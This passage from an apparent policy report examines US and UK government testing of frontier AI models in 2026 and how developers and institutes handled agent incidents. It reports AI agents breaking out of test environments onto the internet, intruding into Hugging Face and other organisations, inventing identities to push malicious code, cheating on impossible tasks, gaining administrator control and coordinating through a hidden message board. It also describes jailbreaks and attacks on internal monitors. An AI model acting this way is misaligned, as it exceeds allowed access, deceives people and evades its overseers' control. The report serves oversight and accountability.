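Earlier in 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which can keep a supplier out of defence contracts. Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose", according to Gizmodo. The dispute was about how a customer could use a product, and nothing public suggests that the centre's test results played a part.

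The penalty against Anthropic could still affect what a developer tells the government. Specialists from several agencies help the centre with its tests, and under the June order the NSA's director decides which models the framework covers. The NSA is part of the department that penalised Anthropic. If Anthropic's staff were deciding whether to show the centre an internal report about a weakness in a new model, a cautious lawyer would probably advise them to hand over only what the agreement requires.

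The order calls for confidentiality and limits on how the government uses a model it receives. But because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot tell whether those limits would stop officials from using a developer's disclosures against it in a contract dispute.

Fear of a penalty does not always reduce cooperation. It seems to have helped DNB, because directors who feared for their posts could reduce the risk by correcting what the examiners found. Anthropic's penalty followed a refusal to change its terms of use, so being frank with the centre about safety would not have prevented it. A penalty unrelated to the examination gives a company a reason to be careful with the government in general, including its examiners.

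Anthropic kept cooperating. The centre apparently tested Anthropic's model in the summer, and Fall held technical meetings with the company. This is evidence that one hostile department does not make voluntary testing impossible. It is weak evidence of candour, though, because a company can hand over a model to show good faith without sharing its doubts about it.

### The arrangements against the six questions

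| Question | The US arrangements since June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Continuity | Weaker on the government's side. Testing continues, but the framework is built around launches and the centre has no permanent director. |
| Scope | Narrow. The framework tests cyber attack skills. No known term reaches governance or safety culture. |
| Access | For models, up to 30 days. Open models are outside the framework. No known term gives access to internal papers or private interviews. |
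| Change | No known duty to act on a finding. The government has blocked and delayed models by other means, with little apparent influence from the centre. |
| Refusal | The order sets no penalty. A developer might fear export controls or lost contracts, but neither follows predictably from refusing a test. |
| Independence | Poor. The White House removed a director, reportedly halted publication and is reportedly taking over supervision of senior staff. |

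The weakness in continuity and independence came from the government. Nothing in the record shows that any developer withdrew from the agreements in these months. Even a company that wanted close, continuing supervision would have struggled to get it from the centre in this condition.

### What the bills in Congress would add

Congress could secure the centre's future without giving it any power over developers. The House Science Committee voted 29–0 in June for a bill, H.R. 9363, that would do roughly that.

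As drafted on 16 June, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would establish the centre in law within NIST under another new name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorise $20 million a year, though Congress would still have to appropriate the money. The director would have to be included in interagency discussions of AI policy at the White House and could send assessments directly to the National Security Council. That would give the centre a route to decision-makers without moving its staff. The director would also have to publish a definition of the systems the centre covers, whereas the NSA's threshold is secret.

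The bill would give the centre only modest security. Its provisions would expire five years after enactment, and the draft gives the director no fixed term or protection against dismissal, so a future White House could repeat what happened in April. The director could publish evaluations but would not have to. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the bill, called its $20 million insufficient and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but then withdrew it. Transformer attributes the lower figure to a House rule that limits how much a bill can authorise.

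Access to models would stay voluntary under the draft. The centre would have to set up a process for voluntary agreements, and its director would have no regulatory, rule-making or enforcement authority. The committee later added work on standards for AI agents and on trends in autonomous AI research, which would broaden what the centre studies without adding to its powers.

A clause on confidentiality could matter more than the money. The centre could not publish information from a developer without that developer's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use the information to regulate the developer's related activities. Companies might speak more freely with this protection. But if the centre learnt that a company was ignoring its own safety staff, it could not give a regulator that information to act on. It is also unclear how much of an evaluation the director could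 publish if it relied on information from the developer. The clause might not protect a company in Anthropic's position, because a government that declines to buy from a supplier is not obviously regulating it.

The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a broader draft bill by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would impose legal requirements on large developers. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish frameworks and reports on their models' risks, according to Cybersecurity Dive. They would also have to hire a private auditor, licensed by the centre, to check that they complied. According to Transformer, companies would not have to follow an auditor's recommendations, and by July the draft had almost no chance in the current Congress because it would override state AI laws.

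Obernolte and Trahan also co-authored the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a November Politico report that Trahan was rewriting the bill and might proceed without Obernolte, who had not signed on to the changes. The new version would override state AI laws only where they are less stringent and would expand safety incident reporting. It would also require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

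The audits in Trahan's rewrite would come closest to covering governance. The voluntary agreements barely reach the work AI systems do inside a company, often long before any launch. An auditor would probably have to find out what the company lets its models do unsupervised and who approved that. The reported changes do not include a power to overrule those decisions or a right for the centre to demand a model for testing. A company could therefore be required to answer questions about its governance but remain free to leave it unchanged.

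Any bill that has not become law when this Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override a veto. Trump's administration still prefers voluntary commitments. On 3 December its task force set dates with the six companies that signed his voluntary accord in September, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The unanimous committee vote suggests that a bill to keep the centre going could win support from both parties. Compulsory audits would need either Trump's signature or enough Republican votes to override his veto.

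## The UK AI Security Institute's access to models

The UK institute avoided most of the upheaval that the US centre went through in 2026. Its budget grew, and it kept publishing findings after the centre's reports had stopped. Its weakness is that most frontier developers are American. It needs the companies' consent to test their models, and that year it began to seem that it might also need the US government's.

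### How the institute gets its models

Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, created the institute around the time of the AI safety summit he hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Leading developers agreed there that governments could test their new models before release. The agreement had no legal force, but Sunak's reason for wanting outside tests is one a regulator could also give. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," he said in an interview for The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

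The AI Security Institute had begun pre-deployment evaluations by February 2024, according to the list of posts on its website. It has since made arrangements with developers one at a time. In September 2025 it described its work with Anthropic and OpenAI as "ongoing voluntary collaborations". That December it agreed a research memorandum with Google DeepMind. In May 2026 it announced a partnership with Microsoft on dangerous capabilities, safeguards and society's resilience to AI, on the same day that the US centre announced its own agreement with the company. The list shows no comparable partnership with Meta or xAI, although xAI has an agreement with the US centre.

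The government does not appear to have published the access agreements, so outsiders can't check how long testers may keep a model, whether a developer has to explain a refusal, or whether it can veto publication. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* announced a February 2025 agreement with Anthropic, but that agreement concerns ways to use AI to help the economy grow.

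More is public about the test results. The institute posts findings on individual models, and in December 2025 it published its first *Frontier AI Trends Report*, based on tests of more than 30 models. The report aggregates results to show broad trends, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). Aggregation protects commercial secrets but puts little pressure on the developer with the worst safeguards. The institute also passes its findings to the companies, through day-to-day contact, and to national security agencies. The companies make the decisions about deployment, according to the UK government's factsheet *AI Security Institute* (2025).

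### What the testers examine

The AI Security Institute studies whether a model could help someone build a weapon or break into a network. Its list of subjects also includes safeguards, alignment (whether a system behaves as its makers intend), control (how people could oversee a system that does not), AI's influence on people's views, and the resilience of society as AI spreads. Its researchers have published a large study of how chatbots persuade people and an analysis of 177,000 tools that AI agents use.

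The institute can point to progress on safeguards. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours between model generations. The testers still got round the safeguards of every system they tested, and protection varied between companies.

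In February 2025, the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and removed bias and freedom of speech from the subjects it would study. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference* that the institute's staff were scientists, not politicians. Supervising governance would require other skills, both there and at the US centre.

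Some of the institute's recent work concerns what happens inside a company before any launch, which the published American terms hardly cover. In July 2026 it described how its staff had attacked frontier developers' internal monitors to see what the monitors would miss. In October it set out the technical practices it thinks developers most urgently need. But a tester can show that a monitor misses an attack without learning who reads the monitor's alerts or whether that person could stop a project.

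### Early access to Mythos and Astra

The UK institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive Claude Mythos Preview for safety testing, according to The Star. It released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model in April 2026, and reported a significant improvement in performance on simulated multi-step attacks.

On 15 April ministers used these tests to warn British companies that AI could now do hacking work that had once required rare expertise. The warning came in *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats*, which Jarvis (2026) co-signed as security minister. A regulator with statutory powers could hardly have worked faster. However, Anthropic had already decided to restrict the model, so the institute didn't have to change the company's mind. The government responded by telling possible victims to protect themselves.

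The institute also tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release in early September. On 28 September it reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out attacks on the software supply chain that nobody had asked for, and did so more often than earlier OpenAI models. *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (The Next Web, September 2026) gives the rate as 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The testers had switched off OpenAI's cyber classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests.

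OpenAI began releasing Astra more than three weeks before the institute published this finding. The company may well have known of it earlier and acted on it, but the public could not have used it to question the launch.

### Refused, late and partial access

In May 2024, months after the Bletchley summit, the MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee found that the institute had been unable to get some developers' models for pre-deployment testing, contrary to the summit agreement. Rowe's *MPs on AI* says the committee called on the next government to identify any developer that had refused. The committee's own notice, *We must fundamentally change the way we think about Artificial Intelligence*, describes the report as its last before the general election. Naming a company needs no legislation and is about the mildest consequence a government can attach to a refusal.

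Timing was central to a dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google released the model in March 2025 but published details of its safety testing only later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its public commitments. Google told TIME that it was keeping them, and that the UK institute and other outside testers had checked its models, including Gemini 2.5. Such checks can help before deployment only if testers get the model before launch, and outsiders usually don't know when testers got it.

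The Business and Trade Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) records a hearing on 8 July at which the MP Charlie Maynard said the institute had been unable to verify the effectiveness of the final configuration of OpenAI's GPT-5.5. He also said it had produced only interim results for Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in a compressed period. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, disputed that the institute had been unable to evaluate the models and offered the committee more detail. The two accounts can both be true, because testers can measure what a model can do without seeing the final version of its safeguards.

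By then, the US government had shown that it could cut off foreign users altogether. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes how Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, directed Anthropic on 12 June to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone until the controls ended on 1 July, according to the University of Surrey. A British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute had received both models before their release (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), but that early access didn't protect Britain from the later ban.

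Anthropic then launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to the institute first. IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which draws on a Financial Times story, reports that this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Minval Politika's *Anthropic отказала Британии в доступе к новой ИИ-модели*, a Russian-language account of the same story, adds that only vetted American organisations received the model at first. Some British officials suspected that the White House had asked for this but had no confirmation.

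Anthropic declined to comment on the decision. A week earlier, it had said it was working with the US government to widen access in the US and abroad as quickly as possible. In response to the reports, the Cabinet Office pointed out that the institute had just tested Astra and was still working with Anthropic.

Later that month the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until American officials had tested them. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security*, counts this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. The interruption seems to have been short. On 12 October the government announced in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026) that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models "following work with leading AI developers and the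 US Government". The announcement did not say whether the institute had received the models before release.

If the reports are right, a developer might have been willing to show its model to British testers in September but put a request from its own government first, so a lack of goodwill from the companies was not the main problem.

### The institute's own incident in July 2026

The AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how AI agents that the institute was testing acted against real people and organisations on the internet between 25 and 28 July. Staff were comparing two simulated networks by giving seven models a hacking challenge, in 122 runs. They had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers to measure the models' full capabilities.

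In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions outside the limits of the test, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented identities to win over the reviewer, who rejected the code. The institute found no evidence of resulting harm, but it acknowledged that in several cases harm had been only narrowly avoided, and that this had depended on people being alert.

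The institute responded well once it noticed the problem. A general security alarm went off on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped the runs within an hour. They briefed the National Cyber Security Centre the same day, according to Pinsent Masons. A week later, the institute published an account that listed its own mistakes. It had no live monitoring designed for the test. Some of the agents had faulty instructions that made the challenge seem impossible by the intended route. The institute had also judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved.

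This was an odd lapse for an organisation that had spent the spring studying containment. In March it had published a benchmark, a standard set of tests, for whether agents can break out of sealed environments. In April it reported that an agent inside one of its own had worked out which organisation was running it. The staff evidently understood the general risk, but nobody made them revisit this test. A supervisor examining a frontier developer would want to find this kind of failure.

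Nobody at the institute had the job of finding the problem. The institute investigated itself and decided on the remedies. It also chose its outside reviewer, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and the two were still settling the scope of the review when the institute published its disclosure. METR was a sensible choice, and the disclosure was more than the law required. But the institute helped set the terms of its own review, and critics dislike much the same arrangement when a developer does it.

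Parliament was not a strong check that summer either. As part of its inquiry into AI, the Business and Trade Committee had asked in July to meet the institute. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, a letter of 7 September to the institute's director, the committee's chair, Byrne (2026), complained that the institute had not confirmed the request for almost two months. The institute had then offered a date when MPs would be away. The delay may have been poor administration while staff were dealing with a serious incident, but a committee with no firm way to get a meeting can't do much day-to-day oversight.

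In October the institute published posts on its new security measures and on why Mythos 5 had behaved as it did. There is no public evidence that Anthropic cited the incident as grounds for withholding its next model, though a developer could reasonably have done so.

### Why ministers defend voluntary access

Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". It had not introduced a bill by December 2025, as LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained. Ministers have since defended the voluntary system by pointing to its results.

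Narayan made the fullest case for the voluntary arrangement at the July hearing. He argued that Parliament should judge it by whether Britain gets to test models before deployment, and said that Britain does. To his knowledge, no country outside the United States had obtained such access by law, and Britain was the only one of them that had it for the closed models of Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He said the companies cooperated because the institute was good at its work, and that anyone proposing a statute instead would have to show that it would do better.

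He also argued that Britain had limited leverage, because none of these companies was incorporated or trained its models there. This understates Google DeepMind's ties to Britain, since its head office is in London, though its parent company is American. He said that stopping a release would achieve less than it seemed, because capable Chinese models were spreading openly and lay beyond British law. Britain would therefore have to strengthen its defences whatever it did about American companies.

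Much of this is persuasive. A legal duty to hand over models might narrow cooperation, with a company supplying only what the law listed and having its lawyers answer the testers' questions. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) points out that, in drafting the law, Parliament would also have to decide whether the duty covered only the underlying model or also an agent with tools, passwords and network access, which can be far more dangerous.

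But Narayan himself called Britain's access "very tenuous", and within two months Anthropic had withheld a model. His argument also accounts for how the institute gets models, but not for what happens after a bad result. When Maynard suggested to him that Britain could not stop a release, he replied, "We cannot stop those models". He did not rule out legislation, and in an October speech he said that the government would "legislate wherever necessary". In the same speech he urged companies not to release systems whose risks they could not control, which relies on the companies' own judgement.

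### The committee's case for a separate regulator

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group that studies data and AI, made the opposing case five days after the hearing. It accepted that the UK institute had excellent technical staff, but argued that their work was disconnected from any regulator's action, which left a gap between identifying risks and preventing them. It proposed a dedicated regulator that could compel access, set conditions for release and intervene when harm appeared, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

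Byrne's committee, by then the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, reached a similar conclusion in *Guardrails for Growth*, published on 18 November. According to a summary by SCL, a society for technology lawyers, the committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session. It identified ten weaknesses, including the lack of statutory powers to obtain models, the lack of compulsory incident reporting and poor protection for whistleblowers. Developers had told MPs that they would not release unsafe models, but the committee found that developers used different thresholds and that each company judged whether it had met its own.

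During development and after launch, the proposed regulator could require independent checks of safety claims, pause high-risk training and testing, delay or forbid deployment, and suspend a service. A material change in a system's capabilities, safeguards or use would trigger a new assessment, so the regulator and developer would stay in contact between releases.

The committee also took evidence on safety culture. Former employees described commercial pressure, restrictive contracts and financial penalties that could discourage staff from speaking up. The committee proposed protecting whistleblowers and giving them channels for reporting. These measures would help people who had already decided to complain, but they don't go as far as DNB, which asks ordinary employees whether they feel able to object. SCL's summary also includes no duty for the regulator to examine how a board reaches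 its decisions, so a strong statute could still leave governance largely unexamined.

### One body or two

The committee divided the work among three parties. Ministers, who answer to Parliament, would decide how much risk society should accept. The institute would supply technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. Companies and the public would then know who had set a limit, what evidence it was based on, and how to challenge it.

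The best reason for keeping the institute and the regulator separate is to protect developers' right to challenge decisions. If the institute measured a danger, judged it too great and blocked the model, a developer that doubted the measurement would have to argue with the people who had made it. Such disputes would be common, and some developers would be right, because evaluation results can change considerably with the set-up, as the 2024 tests of OpenAI's o1 showed.

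The July incident is another reason for a separate regulator, because it showed that the institute's own tests can be high-risk. The committee wants someone to have the power to pause high-risk testing. If the institute held that power, it would have to pause its own tests. A separate regulator could at least in principle stop them too, although Parliament would have to decide whether the regulator's powers extended to a government body.

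The main argument for a single body is expertise. LabourList's article argues that the institute is well placed to become the regulator because it already has the technical knowledge. Few people can test a frontier model properly, and AI companies pay them well. A second organisation would compete for the same recruits and might spend its first years relying on the institute for technical explanations. It could also reproduce the gap that the Ada Lovelace Institute criticised, with one body finding problems and another slowly deciding what to do about them.

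Companies would also answer a single body more quickly, because they would take a tester's findings more seriously if it could delay a launch. But they would probably be less candid. Developers currently let the institute disable their safeguards and probe their internal monitors. If each discovery could become evidence against them, they would involve their lawyers in more meetings and might hesitate to give this access.

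However, separating the institute from the regulator would keep developers candid only if they believed in the separation. Many Dutch bankers did not believe that DNB kept its culture findings out of the fit and proper test. British developers would have more reason to doubt, because the committee wants the institute's evidence to inform the limits that the regulator enforces. Parliament would need a rule on what the institute may pass on. The confidentiality clause in the American bill H.R. 9363 is a very strict example. A workable British rule might keep informal conversations and early test results confidential but require the institute to report a serious danger.

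On balance, two bodies seem better for Britain. The institute would have a legal right of access to models, and a separate body would have the power to stop a model. The institute would no longer depend on an invitation, and developers would have somewhere to appeal. This arrangement would cost more and take longer to set up.

Neither design would solve the problem with Washington. A British regulator could keep a model off the British market, but that is a weak threat when the company has launched only in the United States, as Anthropic reportedly did with Mythos 5.1. The regulator would also struggle to inspect training that takes place in America. The University of Surrey's researchers recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of access with one another and stop relying on commercial contracts. The British and American institutes made a similar agreement in April 2024 to share access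 to models, but it did not prevent the trouble in September 2026.

### More money and a public warning

The government gave the institute an additional £120 million in the Budget of 28 October, several times the US centre's annual budget, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The money could pay for the people and computers that continuing supervision would need, but it does not oblige developers to give the institute access to their models. It does make the institute more useful to developers, which Narayan argues is why they cooperate.

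Andy Burnham, who had become prime minister in July, told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that the world was approaching a "dangerous tipping point". He was referring to AI systems that could build their successors with little or no human involvement. At his request, the institute published a letter it had sent him. The institute believed, though it was highly uncertain, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee them. It told him there was "no reliable evidence" that present safety techniques "will be adequate for substantially more capable systems", as The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* reports.

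Burnham called for international agreement on four principles, set out in 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. People should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and quick to report incidents. Independent experts should be able to check that developers are managing those risks. AI should also serve the public good. Britain will seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies, and the institute will publish proposals for international standards.

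The principle on independent experts comes closest to continuing supervision, because it covers how a company manages risk as well as what its models can do. Burnham did not make it binding, but he asked the companies to be transparent and offered them the institute's help with independent evaluation. He also created a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair.

The government intends to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which would make essential services and data centres report serious attacks within 24 hours. In October ministers said they would consider using the same regime to identify and report serious AI incidents and near misses. This could become the first British legal duty to tell the government about incidents involving frontier models, but ministers had not settled the details or said whom it would cover.

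Burnham's statement came 12 days after the committee asked for a bill and warned that international negotiations must not delay safeguards at home. He had not taken up the committee's proposal for a separate regulator. Stuart Harvey of the data company Datactics wanted the government to go further and consider making transparency a condition of operating in Britain, according to IT Pro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

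### The institute against the six questions

| Question | The UK institute up to November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Continuity | Good with the main developers, who deal with the institute between launches. Access to new models still failed in September 2026. |
| Scope | Wider than the US centre's. It includes alignment, effects on society and some internal monitors, but no known examination of boards or safety culture. |
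| Access | Deep for many models, with safeguards off. No public term gives access to board papers or private interviews with staff. |
| Change | By persuasion. Developers have strengthened safeguards with the institute's help, but they alone decide on deployment. |
| Refusal | Bad publicity and questions in Parliament. No legal penalty. |
| Independence | Partial. The institute has ample public money and publishes critical findings, but it is part of the government and needs developers' consent. |

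The institute's ties to the industry also complicate its independence. It has recruited senior staff from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which is hard to avoid when so few people have the necessary skills. Anthropic and Amazon are among the backers of a research fund that the institute leads, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Sunak, who founded the institute, became an adviser to Anthropic after leaving office. According to the official advice letter on the appointment, there was no suggestion that he had made decisions in expectation of the job. These ties have not visibly softened the institute's findings. It named Anthropic's model as mainly responsible for its July incident while Anthropic was backing the fund.

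Anthropic's refusal to give the institute access tested how the government would respond. The decision made the newspapers, and on 9 September Sir Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised it with Burnham in the Commons. LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’ as Anthropic expert says tech ‘could kill all* reports that Burnham agreed that AI posed risks to national security and spoke of its benefits. He announced no consequence for the company. About a month later the institute was testing the latest models again. The publicity may have helped, or the White House may have finished its own tests.

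## The 2026 agent incidents: who was told, who investigated and who was let in

Under the agreements described so far, governments test models at times the developer expects. Accidents come without warning, and the developer then has to decide whom to tell, how soon, and whether to let outsiders investigate. The published terms of the American agreements do not require developers to report accidents to the US centre. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both faced these decisions because AI agents they were testing had broken into other organisations' computers.

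OpenAI's case is the better documented. The victim was Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it had switched off their usual safeguards and was running them in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. OpenAI had unintentionally included some impossible tasks. Agents looked for ways to cheat, got onto the internet, and were inside Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. The models involved were GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells, and an internal research model, which did most of the damage.

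### How OpenAI found out

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first and stopped it. It published a notice on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and said there that it had reported the matter to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

OpenAI's August technical report gives the company's own chronology. On 17 July its staff contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later an alarm went off inside OpenAI because agents were by then breaking into its own systems. On 20 July staff found Hugging Face passwords and keys among files the agents had stored elsewhere. They contacted Hugging Face, and the two companies realised they were probably investigating the same event. OpenAI (2026) announced this the next day.

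Fox Business' *OpenAI didn't realize its agent was responsible for hack for a week* also recounts a different version, which two people gave to Reuters. They said OpenAI had recognised its own agent on 16 July, when it read Hugging Face's notice. If they are right, OpenAI waited four days before telling the victim. OpenAI replied that Reuters had several things wrong but did not specify which. The disagreement shows that outsiders need some way to check when a company knew about an incident to judge whether it kept a promise to report promptly.

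| Step | The Hugging Face incident, July and August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Event | Agents reached the internet on 8 July and were inside Hugging Face's systems from 11 to 13 July. |
| Discovery by the company | OpenAI dates its first alert to 19 July and the link to Hugging Face to 20 July. Reuters' sources say 16 July. |
| Notice to the victim | 20 July. Hugging Face had already found and stopped the intrusion. |
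| Notice to government | Hugging Face had told law enforcement by 16 July. OpenAI says it also spoke to law enforcement and other authorities. |
| Publication | Hugging Face on 16 July, OpenAI on 21 July, with a full technical report in August. |
| Outside investigation | METR and Redwood Research agreed terms on 29 July and published on 26 August. |

Anthropic announced its case on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's announcement, and OpenAI's admission may well have made Anthropic's easier. Three of Anthropic's models had breached three organisations during badly configured tests that went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*. The public therefore learnt of the earliest tests about three months after they took place.

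OpenAI might have taken longer to investigate if Hugging Face had not published its notice. Many incidents have no outside victim who could publish one. The Decoder reports that METR, the non-profit that evaluates AI models, had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. If agents misbehave only inside a company's own network, the public usually depends on the company to disclose it. OpenAI did publish an account of the damage to its own systems, which no outsider could have seen.

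### The warnings OpenAI missed

OpenAI was unusually frank in its report about the weeks before the break-in. In May, its agents began leaving notes for one another in a shared software store, which became an improvised message board. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the board and other instances of agents reaching the internet when they were not supposed to.

On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test in which agents were using the store as a message board and a route into other parts of the network. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped.

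The store failed under the load on 4 July. Responders investigated and found that agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the store offline, rebuilt it with tighter settings and, on 6 July, told the software's maker about the flaw. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were on the internet again the next day.

OpenAI says the existence of the message board and the importance of the agents' communication "were not apparent" then to the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. It accepts that, in hindsight, some early signals could have prompted a response sooner.

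This was a failure of governance as well as of computer security. People inside OpenAI had seen the behaviour, but the people who could have acted on it either were not told or were not told why it mattered. Testing the model before release would not have found this failure. An examiner working as DNB does would have asked who advised against stopping the test in June, whether that person had the authority to stop it, and who approved the restart in July.

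It is less clear that a supervisor would have prevented the break-in. OpenAI's own specialists had the evidence and did not foresee the break-in, and an outsider reading the same incident log might have done no better. But a supervisor would at least have had a reason other than finishing the tests on time to ask about the alarm of 27 June.

OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw within about a day of investigating the failure. Security staff have long reported such flaws to the maker, so nobody had to work out whether to do it. They had no equally settled custom for reporting that a group of agents had organised itself. OpenAI's planned new procedure would specify which behaviour staff must escalate and who may halt a test. Its list of decisions includes notifying "affected" parties but does not mention governments.

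### Whether a safety institute was told

OpenAI was in touch with the US government from the time it learnt of the breach, according to an unnamed source in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had communicated with law enforcement and "other government authorities" but did not name them. Michael Kratsios, director of the White House science office, had been briefed by 23 July, according to Fox Business' *White House monitoring incident after OpenAI models escaped containment*.

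Searches found no account of a safety institute being told or taking part in the investigation. The US centre could be among the authorities OpenAI had in mind, since the two had worked together for nearly two years, but neither publicised any role for the centre. By contrast, when the UK institute discovered misconduct by its own agents that month, it told Britain's National Cyber Security Centre the same day.

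OpenAI's announcement of 21 July cited the UK institute's tests as evidence that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol could carry out long hacking operations. The institute had therefore measured the capability that caused the harm, but it had no known role when the harm occurred.

OpenAI says it never intended to release the research model. The US centre had tested some unreleased models by then, but its staff would have needed to know this one existed in order to test it.

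### How METR and Redwood got in

On 28 July METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents. Companies would keep systematic records of agents' misbehaviour and have independent researchers investigate the most serious cases, or at least review the company's own investigation. METR reached an agreement with OpenAI the next day.

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, a group that studies how to keep AI systems under control, carried out the investigation. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes its terms in detail. The researchers took no payment from OpenAI but accepted free use of its models, which they valued at roughly $400,000.

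The original plan was for two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI first gave the team about 285 records of agents' work, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Each record included the agent's raw chain of thought, the working notes a model writes before it acts. Companies rarely show these to outsiders. The team wrote up its findings and noted what the data could not establish. OpenAI then invited it back for two days in early August, and the team again described what was missing. OpenAI invited it back a second time and supplied nearly 1,200 records, some of which the team had already seen.

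The investigators spent six days on site and obtained about 1,300 records, along with a copy of the message board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. To check whether OpenAI had left anything out, they picked 100 messages at random and looked for the agent that had written each one. They concluded that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board.

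The investigators also questioned nine OpenAI researchers, whom they found forthcoming. They could not search OpenAI's systems themselves and had to ask for what they wanted. They also could not question the research model, because OpenAI had cut off access to it after the incident, including, the company told them, for its own researchers. That was a reasonable precaution, but it meant the investigators could study only what the model had done, and could not test what it would do in a slightly different situation.

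The three investigators could not read such long records in six days, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation. They found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about and described bad behaviour too charitably. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. A public body with its own computers might avoid this problem by using another developer's model, if OpenAI let it take the records off site.

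### What OpenAI kept out of the investigation

The investigators answered seven questions. Six covered which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, on whether the design of the hacking test had contributed to the misbehaviour. This was a fair question, and the answer might help the company.

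OpenAI also set the period, from 26 June to 13 July. It chose the first date because a model first gained administrator access to the software store that day, and the second because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then. The period left out the message boards of May and the break-in to OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The investigators concentrated on events from 7 July onwards, so they barely examined the warnings of late June.

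The agreement omitted three subjects from METR's proposal. The team did not examine whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. The parties also excluded the strength of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach, the quality of the company's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat.

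METR and Redwood examined the agents' behaviour and did not assess OpenAI's decisions or culture. The nine interviews covered what the agents had done and how OpenAI had assembled the data. No interviewer had the job of finding out whether staff had felt able to stop a test. DNB would start with that kind of question and put it to junior staff and board members as well as researchers.

OpenAI reviewed its own conduct. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of senior safety staff, and the Safety and Security Committee of its foundation's board oversaw the investigation and the repairs. OpenAI also used outside lawyers and retained security experts from CrowdStrike to assist them. CrowdStrike may have seen more of the company's systems than METR did, but it was working for the company and its lawyers. In August OpenAI was still reviewing how it responds to incidents in training and testing, which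 is what a supervisor of governance would most want to see.

### Who could change the report

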